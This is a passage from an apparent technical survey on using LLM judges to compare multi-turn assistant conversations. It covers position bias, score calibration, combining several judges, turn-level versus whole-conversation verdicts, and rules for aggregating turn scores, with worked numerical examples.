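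Eleven of the 17 problems were missed clarifications. A random sample of 120 pairs would contain about 23 of that type, so nearly half of those the researchers read were doubtful. Bad labels may therefore account for some of the difficulty of this flaw. It is often unclear whether an assistant should have asked a question, as with B's question about the Gulbenkian, so an evaluator who wants consistent verdicts on this point has to give the judge a rule. Under one of the revised prompts in RankJudge, failing to ask is a flaw only if the user's question was truly ambiguous and the answer would have changed with its meaning.

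### Separate scores or a direct choice

For short replies, judges usually do better when they choose between two than when they score each one, but for long conversations the opposite can be true. In Züfle and colleagues' main test, each conversation was between two strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then filled in a survey about how it went. The judges either scored each conversation from 0 to 10 or chose the more successful of two. Some pairs were easy, with one of the 91 best conversations and one of the 35 worst, while the ordinary pairs were more closely matched.

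| Judge | Easy, scores | Easy, choice | Ordinary, scores | Ordinary, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (audio) | 93.6% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (text) | 94.3% | 55.0% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B (text) | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (text) | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Always pick the longer transcript | 83.2% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Omni, the two judges that nearly always picked the first conversation, could tell good conversations from bad ones when they read them separately but not when they read them together. Qwen3.5 performed about the same either way. All four judges are open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and the reported results use the best prompt for each, which inflates them. Stronger models may well be better at judging two transcripts together. Still, on ordinary pairs, no judge beat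 the length rule by much more than 5 points.

Tang, Liu and colleagues also tried both methods on 100 of their pairs. The two rankings of the 21 judges were similar (correlation 0.81). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation more than 4 points above the flawed one on a ten-point scale, while the gap for the three weakest judges was less than 1 point.

A reasonable first step is to have the judge choose between the two conversations twice, swapping their order the second time. If its choice often changes with the order, scoring each conversation separately is worth trying.

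LLM judges, like people, also use the same scale differently. Züfle and colleagues correct for this with 32 conversations that people have already rated. A new judge scores the same 32, and a simple formula matches its average and spread to the human ones:

adjusted score = μ_h + (σ_h / σ_m)(score − μ_m).

Here μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, and μ_m and σ_m are those of the judge's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094. Suppose one judge's scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and it gives A 0.60. Another judge's scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and it gives B 0.72. B's raw score is higher, but after adjustment A scores higher, with 0.88 to B's 0.82.

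If one judge scored both assistants, the formula can't change the winner, because it keeps that judge's scores in the same order. It also can't make a bad judge accurate. Züfle and colleagues applied it to 200 flight-booking calls, 160 with AI agents and 40 with a human agent, and it brought the judges' scores onto a similar scale. But the best judge agreed with the majority of human raters about which agent had handled the task better in only 64.7% of pairs. Individual people agreed with that majority in 84.2% of pairs, and picking the shorter call would have matched it in 65.0%.

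### Combining several judges in one model

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but each verdict costs several times as much. Tang, Feng and colleagues trained a small model, MTDEval, to reproduce the combined verdicts of five large judges. They collected about 11,000 pairs of conversations and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash pick the better conversation in each pair or declare a tie.

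MTDEval gives each conversation x a quality score f(x). The probability that B is better than A is

P = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ)),

where σ is the uncertainty in each score. Training also estimates how reliable each judge is. Judge j has a probability α_j of choosing B when B is better, and β_j of choosing A when A is better. For each pair, training tries to make the judges' actual votes as likely as possible:

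probability of the votes = P × (probability of these votes if B is better) + (1 − P) × (probability of these votes if A is better).

Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy can overrule a majority. Suppose A and B start out equally likely to be better. A judge that is right 90% of the time votes for B, and two that are right 60% of the time vote for A. The odds in favour of B are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so B is probably better despite losing the vote.

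On its developers' own test of everyday conversations, MTDEval matched human preferences in 81.9% of untied pairs, slightly ahead of the four large judges tested alongside it (78.2% to 80.7%). It also did better than every version trained on a single judge's votes. It took 0.19 seconds per pair, while other small judges took 0.45 to 4.77 seconds. Because it scores each conversation separately, it has no position bias.

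The method's weak point is its assumption that the judges make mistakes independently. If all five favor long replies, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence and learns the same preference. The researchers limited this by keeping the replies in each training pair similar in length, but they couldn't control for every preference the judges might share. The training conversations were also about daily life and had two to ten turns, so MTDEval may do worse on technical or much longer conversations.

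### Quality scores and finished tasks

A judge can be consistent and unbiased and still measure the wrong thing. In ToolTurns, where assistants look things up for a simulated user who makes three requests, Gholami and colleagues had one LLM judge assess every conversation in two ways. It scored five qualities, which they combined as

quality = 0.3 × correctness + 0.2 × (consistency + relevance + efficiency) + 0.1 × adaptability.

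Separately, it judged whether the assistant had fully resolved each request. The two measures ranked the nine assistants very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23.

| Assistant | Quality score | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 (1st) | 56.3% (8th) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 (2nd) | 69.6% (1st) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 (3rd) | 67.5% (3rd) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 (7th) | 67.9% (2nd) |

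GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest lookups and wrote consistent replies, so it scored high on efficiency and consistency even when it hadn't found what the user wanted. On one problem, it scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests.

The correlation of 0.23 depends heavily on GPT-5.4-mini. Without it, the correlation among the other eight assistants rises to 0.64. The results also call for caution because the judge, GPT-OSS, was one of the nine assistants, and the two GPT-OSS models took the last two places in RankJudge. People agreed with the judge fairly well on whether a request was resolved (κ = 0.68) and less well on the five qualities (weighted κ = 0.53). The judge was given only the lookups for the current request, so it could mark an assistant as failing when it had correctly reused something it found earlier.

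Even if the correlation were 0.64, the two measures could still often produce different winners. To find out which assistant was more useful, an evaluator should have the judge decide, for each request, whether the user got what they asked for before comparing how well the conversations read. In the Lisbon example, the judge would have to check whether a vegetarian could follow A's final plan before giving A credit for the better-looking table.

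## Judging one reply at a time

A judge who has read two 20-turn conversations may be sure that one is better without being able to name the reply that made the difference. Turn verdicts, in which the judge picks the better reply at each turn, help to find that reply. But a judge who looks at one turn may not know what came before it and can't know what comes after.

### Shared history or own histories

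When both assistants reply to the same conversation history, the judge can compare their replies on equal terms, but neither assistant has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. If each assistant instead continues from its own earlier replies, a mistake stays in the history, and the judge may count it again at every later turn.

Suppose A wrongly tells the Lisbon traveller at turn 2 that a museum is open on Mondays. A then plans Monday around the museum at turn 3 and lists it in the final table at turn 4. B's only mistake is a wrong total at turn 4. Each assistant has made one mistake, but A loses turns 2 and 3, and either could win turn 4.

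Some of that is fair, since A had two chances to correct itself and misled the traveller three times. But the error coming early doesn't make the final plan worse. A judge can also be too lenient. One that checks only whether each reply fits the earlier ones will pass turns 3 and 4 because they agree with turn 2. It is better to have the judge mark each fault as new or carried over, and to count the two kinds separately.

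### Missing history

A judge who sees only the current turn can't notice when a reply contradicts or repeats an earlier one, or forgets an earlier instruction. Suppose a user tells a cooking assistant, "No nuts, please, and metric units only." The assistant suggests a lentil curry for Monday and adds that it freezes well. Two turns later, the user asks what to make on Friday. The assistant answers, "Try a lentil curry with two cups of lentils and a handful of cashews. It doesn't freeze, so eat it the same day." This reply seems helpful on its own, but it repeats Monday's dish, contradicts the advice about freezing and breaks both of the user's rules.

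People who haven't read the earlier messages tend to judge a reply more leniently. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Three workers judged whether each reply was relevant to the request, after reading none, some or all of the earlier messages. With no history, they rated more replies as relevant and agreed with each other less, with a κ of 0.53, compared with 0.70 when they had read everything. In a comparison of two assistants, this leniency favours the one that forgets what was said earlier in the conversation.

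Workers' agreement (κ) rose to 0.75 when they saw only the current exchange and the user's first stated request, so they didn't always need to read everything. But these users tended to want the same kind of film throughout. A worker using this shortcut would notice the sardines in A's table, because "I'm vegetarian" is in the first message, but would miss a broken rule that the user had added at turn 6. The study also had no ratings from the users themselves, so higher agreement may not mean the workers judged more accurately.

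### Missing hindsight

Even a judge who has read the full history doesn't know how the conversation will continue. For example, a user writes, "Recommend a laptop for my daughter. She starts university in September." One assistant asks what she will study, while the other recommends a light, cheap model and explains why students like it. The second reply looks more helpful at turn 1.

The first user answers, "Architecture," and by turn 4 has chosen a laptop that can run design software. The second user discovers at turn 4 that the light laptop can't run it and has to start again. If the daughter had been going to study history, the question would have used a turn and changed nothing. A judge who has read only as far as turn 1 can't tell which case this is.

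Training data often comes from people who rank possible next replies without seeing how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so often guess what an ambiguous question means. They instead judged clarifying questions by their results. Simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question answered the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave each of them a final answer. The clarifying question got credit for every user who received the answer they expected.

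The table shows how three small models did after training on each kind of judgment. F1 here measures how much the models' answers overlapped with those the users expected.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Questions judged without the user's answer | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Questions judged by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

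The last two rows also differ in how the replies were judged. The judgments without hindsight came from a general program that predicts which replies people prefer, while those with hindsight came from checking final answers against known correct ones. Some of the 4 to 6 point gain may come from having the correct answers. Hindsight helped less with deciding *when* to ask. A Llama 2 model trained to choose between asking and answering scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random.

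A user's next message can also reveal a fault that the judge would have missed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions. In one type of error, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes every account. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a user's comment on the error and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the comment.

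The most informative cases are those in which only the revision made with the comment fixed the error. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, the judge preferred the fixed one 80.9% of the time. When the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, the judge did so only 54.6% of the time, with ties counted as failures. An error that a strong model can't find without help is hard to spot, so it isn't surprising that the judge, another strong model, often missed it too.

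In real conversations, the judge picked the revision that solved the user's problem in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the stronger one. These figures are less certain because a language model labelled which revisions had solved the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human check (κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

An evaluator can give the judge some hindsight by showing it the user's next message. This works only if the user read the reply before writing that message, so it doesn't work when the user's messages are fixed.

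### Adding up the steps

It is always possible to write the value of a conversation as a sum over turns. Let V(h) be the value of a conversation that has reached history h, and let h_{T+1} be the finished conversation. Then

V(h_{T+1}) = V(h_1) + Σ_{t=1}^{T} [V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)].

When the steps are added up, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Both assistants start from the same opening message, so V(h_1) is the same for both. The assistant whose steps have the larger sum therefore has the better conversation.

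A judge scores how good a reply looks, which may differ from how much it helps the conversation as a whole. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Oslo on Monday and wants to spend as little as possible. One reply offers a €90 ticket that can't be changed, and another offers a flexible ticket for €120. The judge picks the €90 ticket. The user's next message is "My meeting has moved to Thursday. Please change the flight." The €90 ticket is now useless, and the two possible replies offer new tickets for €110 and €150. The judge picks the €110 ticket, which brings the total to €200.

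| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the cheaper reply each time | €90 | €110 | €200 |
| Starting with the flexible ticket | €120 | €0 | €120 |

The judge chose the cheaper reply at both turns and ended up with the more expensive conversation. Let V be minus the lowest total cost still possible with these user messages. V is −120 at the start and −200 after the €90 ticket and the news about the meeting. The first reply looked €30 better than the alternative, but it lowered V by 80. The second reply left V unchanged because it was the cheapest option remaining.

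Hindsight can also mislead, because how a reply turns out depends partly on the user's next message. The assistant that offered the cheap ticket couldn't have known that the meeting would move. If p is the chance that it does, the cheap ticket costs 90 + 110p on average, which is less than 120 whenever p is below about 27%. In a single script where the meeting moves, the flexible ticket looks like the better choice, although it may be a poor one for most travellers. Evaluators therefore need many scripts, with surprises about as common as they are in real life.

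Shani and colleagues prove a version of the sum for preferences. They take the conversations B would produce and consider, at each turn, how much A's chance of eventually beating B would change if A rather than B wrote that reply, with A writing all the later replies in either case. Leaving aside a term that only matters in training, the sum of these changes over the turns, averaged over B's conversations, equals A's chance of beating B minus 50%. Both replies at each turn follow the same history, so a shared history doesn't in itself make turn verdicts wrong. But the judge has to consider how the conversation would end, not just how the reply looks.

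A program can estimate how a reply affects the rest of the conversation by continuing the conversation several times from that reply. *CollabLLM* (2025), a method for training assistants, does this with simulated users and rewards replies that lead to better conversations. It reports 17.6% higher satisfaction and 10.4% less time spent in a study with 201 people. When the user's messages are fixed, the evaluator doesn't need simulated users and can have the assistant answer the rest of the script. But this produces whole conversations that the evaluator can compare directly, so the method is mainly useful for finding out which reply mattered.

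### What turn verdicts do well

A judge can notice many faults in a reply, such as a wrong sum, an invented restaurant or an unnecessary refusal, without reading what comes after it. Judging each reply also helps the developer locate the fault, which a judge who assesses only the whole conversation may miss altogether.

This is especially useful for assistants that fill in a booking form as they talk. *SAGE* (2026) describes a turn in which the assistant's reply is fluent and on topic, but doesn't show that the assistant has recorded a detail nobody gave, dropped one the user had just supplied and confirmed too early. An LLM judge that reads the transcript accepts the turn, while a program that compares the form before and after the turn detects the failure.

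Judging whether a reply suited the user is harder. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, argue that scores for whole conversations give too little weight to the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied. They had users' own ratings of 6,474 replies on tasks such as planning trips and choosing gifts. General LLM judges predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21. A judge that also had a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36, which is still weak.

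Judging one reply at a time can take little computation, because evaluators can test many assistants on the same stored history and need only one new reply from each. But if an LLM judge rereads the full history at each of 20 turns, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns per assistant, compared with 20 for one verdict on the whole conversation. Evaluators can reduce this reading by judging only a few chosen turns or by shortening the history, though a shortened history may leave out a message the judge needs.

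In *TD-Eval*, Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues (2025) judge both single replies and whole conversations to test assistants that make bookings and handle orders. Nine models talked to simulated users. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fitted the conversation, matched the database and followed the rules for that service. Separately, it compared whole conversations in pairs to rank the models.

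In one of the researchers' examples, the assistant recommends a restaurant although its database search found none. It later replaces the recommendation, so the conversation scores 100% on the usual measure of task success, but the faulty reply gets a lower turn score. However, they warn that if one assistant averages 4.2 per turn and another 4.0, you can't tell from those averages which one met the user's goals or recovered better from its mistakes.

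The two methods ranked the models differently. Among the seven models with both results, Llama 3.1 405B came second on turn scores but fifth on whole conversations. GPT-4o rose from fourth to second and GPT-4o-mini from fifth to third. Since GPT-4o was also the judge, self-preference may explain part of their rise.

GPT-4o's turn scores agreed with people's about as well as people's scores agreed with each other, with both at 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, nearly 90% of the scores used to measure agreement between people were 4 or 5, and a judge can match such scores without telling two good assistants apart. People also scored conversations separately instead of comparing them, so the study doesn't show whether they would have picked the same winners as GPT-4o.

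### Judging the last reply of a long conversation

Many tests for long conversations give every assistant the same history and judge only the final reply. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) studied how well LLM judges do this, using existing collections of conversations with at least four user messages, each with two possible final replies and a label for the better one. GPT-4o got credit only if it picked the right reply with the two shown in either order, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. With a simple prompt, it succeeded on 55.7% of the pairs in Anthropic's test set, 75.1% in WildFeedback and 75.8% in Nectar. Conversations with at least seven user messages weren't consistently harder.

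The researchers then had GPT-4o label what each message does, such as asking, thanking or correcting, before choosing a reply. If its choices in the two orders disagreed, it compared the replies on twelve rules of good conversation, such as being relevant and saying enough. If its choices still disagreed, it chose again with a prompt that asked for an explanation. Accuracy rose to 64.1%, 80.2% and 80.5%.

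Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which counts a tie as a failure, so even breaking ties by coin toss would raise accuracy. On Anthropic's test set, the two tie-breaking steps added 4.3 percentage points of right verdicts and 6.6 points of wrong ones, so a coin toss would have done slightly better. On WildFeedback, they added 7.2 points of right verdicts and 3.4 points of wrong ones, which is better than chance. Ramnath and colleagues also found many pairs in which the two replies were about equally good, so a tie would be the right verdict, but the labels don't allow ties.

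People find these judgments difficult too. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a collection of conversations by professional writers. Language models read each conversation up to some point and wrote the next message. Five people then rated how similar the model's message was to the writer's own line in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation. Average agreement between pairs of people was low (κ = 0.33), and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

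An LLM judge giving yes-or-no answers matched the most common human answer 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but 80% when only three or four did. Subasic and colleagues found that LLM judges' scores correlated only 0.23 to 0.40 with people's content ratings, while a simple measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58. They conclude that LLM judges are weak evaluators of long conversations. But people had rated how close each message was to the writer's line, which gives a similarity measure an advantage. A good reply that takes the conversation in another direction scores low on both people's ratings and the similarity measure.

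People found the models' messages reasonable about equally often, so UPHELD mostly shows which model writes like the scriptwriters. It also illustrates the problem of judging a reply without seeing what follows. In one example, someone is shopping for a car and the model replies with six questions, which the annotator marked as not a reasonable continuation. Six questions at once may well be too many, but the annotator couldn't see whether the answers would have led to a better choice.

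*TurnWise* uses a shared history to test whether a model writes worse replies in a conversation than it does to a single message. The last user message in each test makes sense on its own, so the model can answer it once after a conversation on a related topic and once without any history. GPT-4.1 then picks the better answer. If the history makes no difference, the answer written in the conversation should win 50% of the time.

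| Model | Win rate against its own single-message answers | Win rate against GPT-4's single-message answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | 48.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% | 52.4% |

Of the four models, GPT-5 Chat has the highest win rate against GPT-4, but its answers get worse in a conversation. Qwen 3 8B's answers don't, although it is much weaker overall. Comparing each model with itself separates the effect of the history from general ability, which comparing two assistants can't do. It doesn't show which assistant is better, though, since a user would still be better off with GPT-5 Chat.

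A win rate below 50% may not always mean the answers are worse. A model that has already explained something may sensibly leave it out the second time, and its answer will then look thin next to one written from scratch. The win rates against GPT-4 are corrected for length, but those in the self-comparison aren't.

A training experiment in TurnWise also raises doubts about what the self-comparison measures. Extra training on 10,000 conversations raised one model's win rate against its own single-message answers from 30.1% to 41.9%. When the researchers kept only the first user message and reply from each conversation, the win rate still rose to 40.2%. So most of the improvement came from more chat data of any kind, not from practice with long conversations.

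## Combining turn verdicts into one preference

A judge who compares two five-turn conversations one turn at a time reaches five verdicts. A developer choosing between the assistants needs a combining rule to turn them into one. Reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same verdicts because they rest on different assumptions about what makes a conversation good.

### Six rules

Let s_t^A and s_t^B be the judge's scores for the two replies at turn t. Let x be the number of turns that A wins and y the number that B wins.

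| Rule | A wins the conversation when |
|---|---|
| Mean score | (1/T) Σ s_t^A > (1/T) Σ s_t^B |
| Majority of turns | x > y |
| Squared share | x² / (x² + y²) > ½ |
| Worst turn | min_t s_t^A > min_t s_t^B |
| Last turn | s_T^A > s_T^B |
| Rising weights | Σ w_t s_t^A > Σ w_t s_t^B, with w_1 < w_2 < … < w_T |

The mean lets good replies make up for bad ones. That suits a user with several separate requests, such as a synonym, a recipe and a train time, because a poor recipe doesn't make the train time less useful.

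The majority rule gives each turn one vote, however large the winner's lead. It works when the judge names winners without giving scores, and one extreme score can't decide the result. But a turn lost with a disastrous reply counts the same as one lost with a slightly dull reply.

In a single conversation, the squared share and the majority always give the same winner, but they differ when an evaluator averages over several conversations. Suppose A wins all six turns of one conversation and two of six turns in each of two others. A's average share of the turns is 56%, but its average squared share is 47%, and it wins only one of the three conversations by majority. The squared share is a compromise between counting every turn equally and counting only who won each conversation.

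The worst-turn rule fits conversations in which one reply can do harm that the others can't undo, such as recommending a lethal dose of a medicine. The rule is too harsh for ordinary chat, where an assistant with one weak reply would score the same as an assistant with ten. It is also sensitive to the judge's errors. If 20 replies are equally good and the judge's scores scatter around their true value with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest score will be about 1.9 points too low on average. The judge should therefore recheck the lowest-scoring replies before deciding the result.

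Judging by the last turn makes sense when the earlier turns only prepare for a final product, like the table the Lisbon traveller takes along, but not when the user's last message is "Thanks, that's all." With fixed user turns, whoever writes the script decides which reply counts under this rule.

Rising weights make later replies count more without ignoring the early ones. With w_t = t, for example, the fifth turn counts five times as much as the first. This suits conversations in which the user and the assistant improve a document draft by draft, but the choice of weights is hard to justify. The result can range from close to the mean, when the weights are nearly equal, to close to the last turn's verdict, when they rise very steeply.

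### Four good replies and a bad one

Suppose A's replies score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and B's score 7 at every turn.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.8 | 7.0 | B |
| Majority of turns | 4 turns | 1 turn | A |
| Squared share | 0.94 | 0.06 | A |
| Worst turn | 2 | 7 | B |
| Last turn | 2 | 7 | B |
| Rising weights (w_t = t), as an average | 6.0 | 7.0 | B |

The scores alone can't show which rule is right. If the user was chatting about films and A's last reply recommended one the user had already seen, the majority verdict for A seems fair. If the user was asking about painkillers and A's last reply recommended a dangerous dose, B did better, and would have even if A had scored 10 on the other four turns.

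Moving A's bad reply to the beginning changes the winner under two rules. With scores of 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8, A wins the last turn by 8 to 7 and the weighted average by 7.6 to 7.0. The other four rules don't depend on the order of the turns.

The mean gives the closest result and the one that is easiest to overturn. If the judge had given A's last reply a 4, A would have won by 7.2 to 7.0. The winner also depends on how the judge spaces the scores. Squaring every score keeps all the replies in the same order but changes the averages to 52 for A and 49 for B, so A wins. An evaluator who uses the mean assumes that the step from 2 to 3 matters as much as the step from 7 to 8. The majority, worst-turn and last-turn rules don't need this assumption.

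### When criteria and turns disagree

Judges often compare replies on several criteria, so the evaluator has a second way to add up the verdicts. In this example, each cell shows which assistant did better on one criterion at one turn.

| Turn | Accuracy | Following instructions | Clarity | Winner of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
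| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Winner of the criterion | B | B | B | |

A wins three of the five turns, but B wins three turns on accuracy, three on instruction following and three on clarity. An evaluator who first combines the criteria within each turn will choose A, while one who first combines the turns within each criterion will choose B.

This is Ostrogorski's paradox, from the theory of voting. Hans Daudt and Douglas Rae described it in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski. In their version, the rows are voters, the columns are political issues, and each voter supports the party they agree with on most issues. A party can then win the election even though, on every issue, most voters disagree with it. Laffond and Laine (2009) put it the other way round, saying that deciding each issue by majority can produce an overall outcome that a majority would vote down.

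The paradox arises because a majority vote discards the margin. A wins its three turns by two criteria to one, while B wins its two turns by three to nothing. B has 9 of the 15 cells, but six of them come from just two turns. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* treats the election as one case of the more general problem of combining a table of judgments in two stages. Averages with the same weights throughout avoid the paradox, because a table's total is the same whether one adds the rows or the columns first.

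Weights can also differ from turn to turn. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer study voters who each decide how important an issue is. A judge similarly cares most about accuracy when the user asks for a price and most about clarity when the user asks for a table. Using one set of weights for the whole conversation loses that distinction.

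Conflicts like this aren't rare when two assistants are close. With three turns and three criteria, the two orders of combining give different winners in 72 of the 512 ways to fill in the table, or 14% of the time if every cell were a coin flip. Real verdicts on accuracy and clarity tend to agree, so the true figure is probably lower. An evaluator can avoid the problem by adding up all the cells, or by deciding before seeing the results which majority to take first.

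### Turn verdicts against whole-conversation verdicts

In 2022, Smith and colleagues tested whether people distinguish two chatbots more clearly by judging individual turns or whole conversations. The chatbots are now obsolete, so the numbers don't apply to current ones, but the study still shows how the rule for combining turn verdicts can affect the result.

Each conversation had six turns. A paid worker played a character based on two sentences, and the worker's first message was always "Hi!" The researchers compared five methods.

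| Method | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Pairwise, each turn | Chats and picks the better of two replies at every turn, with a shared history |
| Pairwise, whole conversations | Reads two finished chats, each between a person and a chatbot, and picks the better chatbot, as in ACUTE-Eval |
| Pairwise, self-chats | Does the same with chats in which each chatbot talks to itself |
| Single chatbot, each turn | Chats with one chatbot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting |
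| Single chatbot, whole conversation | Rates that chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end |

Each pair compared BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with another model. In the length pair, the other model was the same chatbot without a 20-token minimum for replies. In the size pair, it was a version with 90 million parameters. In the fine-tuning pair, it was a model of the same size trained on Reddit posts but not trained further on dialogue.

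Workers answered questions about which chatbot they preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting. For each pair of chatbots and each question, judging turns took 5.73 hours of work on average and judging whole conversations took 6.03. The two single-chatbot methods used the same sessions, which took 4.39 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions.

These are BlenderBot 3B's win rates on the preference question when workers judged each turn:

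| Pair | Share of turns, all six | Share of turns, 2 to 6 | Squared share, 2 to 6 | Majority, 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 63% | 67% | 72% | 74% |
| Size | 48% | 52% | 53% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 82% | 88% | 93% |

Much of the increase from left to right comes from the majority rule, which enlarges a lead without any new evidence. If a chatbot has an 82% chance of winning each turn and the turns are independent, it will win at least three of five turns 96% of the time. The observed 93% is slightly lower, perhaps because one person judged every turn in a conversation, so the verdicts were correlated.

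A majority rule can raise the win rate but weaken the evidence that one chatbot is better. Suppose a chatbot wins 67% of the turns in 30 conversations, with five independent verdicts in each. That is about 4.2 standard errors above 50%. Taking the majority verdict in each conversation should raise the win rate to 80%, but that is only about 3.2 standard errors above 50%, because 150 verdicts have become 30. Smith and colleagues saw this loss of precision when they split their verdicts into blocks of 45 minutes' work. In the size pair, the standard deviation of the win rate between blocks was 8 percentage points for single turns and 24 for majorities.

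The next table compares the majority rule with the other methods, again on the preference question.

| Method | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise turns 2 to 6, by majority | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise, self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single chatbot, turns 3 to 6, by majority | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single chatbot, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

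Turn verdicts separated the fine-tuning pair far better than whole-conversation verdicts did. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious during a chat but easier to miss when reading a finished one. They also suggest that small differences, like those in the size pair, are easier to see over a whole conversation.

The second explanation has little support. Judging from the percentages, the turn verdicts came from only 39 conversations for the size pair and 27 for the fine-tuning pair. In the size pair, BlenderBot 3B won 19 of the 39 (95% interval 34% to 64%), so the whole-conversation figure of 56% isn't clearly different. In the fine-tuning pair, it won 25 of the 27 (95% interval 77% to 98%), which is clearly above 70%.

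Even there, the methods differ in more than the combining rule. The people who judged turns had taken part in the conversation and saw both chatbots reply to the same history, while those who judged whole conversations read two separate chats by other people. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap between 93% and 70% comes from judging turns and how much from taking part.

Smith and colleagues also chose the version of the turn method that separated the chatbots most. They dropped the first turn, on which BlenderBot 3B had beaten the smaller chatbot only 26% of the time, apparently because it was less likely to open with "Hi" or "Hello". If evaluators try several rules and keep the one with the largest gap, they will usually find a large gap, so it is better to choose the rule before seeing the verdicts.

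A high win rate shows that a method detects some difference between the chatbots, but the difference may not be quality. The researchers expected BlenderBot 3B to be better in every pair, so they counted a higher win rate as a success for the method. But in the length pair, the two chatbots were the same model, and one had to write longer replies. Self-chats may have reached 82% only because readers notice length most easily when two whole transcripts are side by side.

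Mixing the methods did not automatically improve the results. Smith and colleagues drew one turn verdict for every five self-chat verdicts and got win rates of 80%, 54% and 69% for the three pairs. Pooling verdicts this way gives a weighted average, which must fall between the two methods' win rates. Combining the turn and final ratings of single chatbots worked slightly better. Workers needed a little less time to reach a significant result when the final rating counted five or ten times as much as the turn ratings than when it was used alone.

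In the single-chatbot sessions, each worker also gave both turn ratings and a final rating. In a regression that predicted the final rating from the turn ratings, later turns generally had larger weights. Smith and colleagues suggest this may be recency bias, where people remember the latest replies best. But by turn 6, a worker may already have an overall opinion of the chatbot and rate the reply accordingly. The turn rating would then predict the final rating because both reflect that opinion.

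*A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) still organises human evaluation by Smith and colleagues' categories and repeats some of their advice on which method to use. That advice is based on three pairs of chatbots, and Smith and colleagues say it would take many more to support it. The size pair, whose differences were hard to see, is probably a better guide to current comparisons than the fine-tuning pair, because today's assistants seldom write nonsense.

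An evaluator can use the same kind of regression to choose a combining rule. This requires turn scores and whole-conversation verdicts for the same pairs. The formula is

P(A wins) = σ(Σ w_t (s_t^A − s_t^B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and fitting the formula to the verdicts gives the weights w_t. Roughly equal weights support the mean, and one large weight at the end supports the last-turn rule. To test the worst-turn rule, the evaluator can add the difference between the two assistants' lowest scores as another term. The evaluator should then check whether the fitted rule predicts verdicts on pairs left out of the fit. The rule will copy any recency bias in the verdicts, so accurate predictions show only that it matches people's judgments, which may be poor.

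### Learning turn values from whole-conversation verdicts

It is also possible to start with verdicts on whole conversations and learn the value of each reply from them, without asking anybody to score a turn. The method comes from work on robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A program then learned a value r for every step in a clip. Applied to conversations, their formula is

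P(A beats B) = σ(Σ r_A − Σ r_B),

where Σ r_A is the sum of the values of A's replies and Σ r_B is the same for B. If A's total is higher by 1, A should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the values until these probabilities match people's choices as well as possible.

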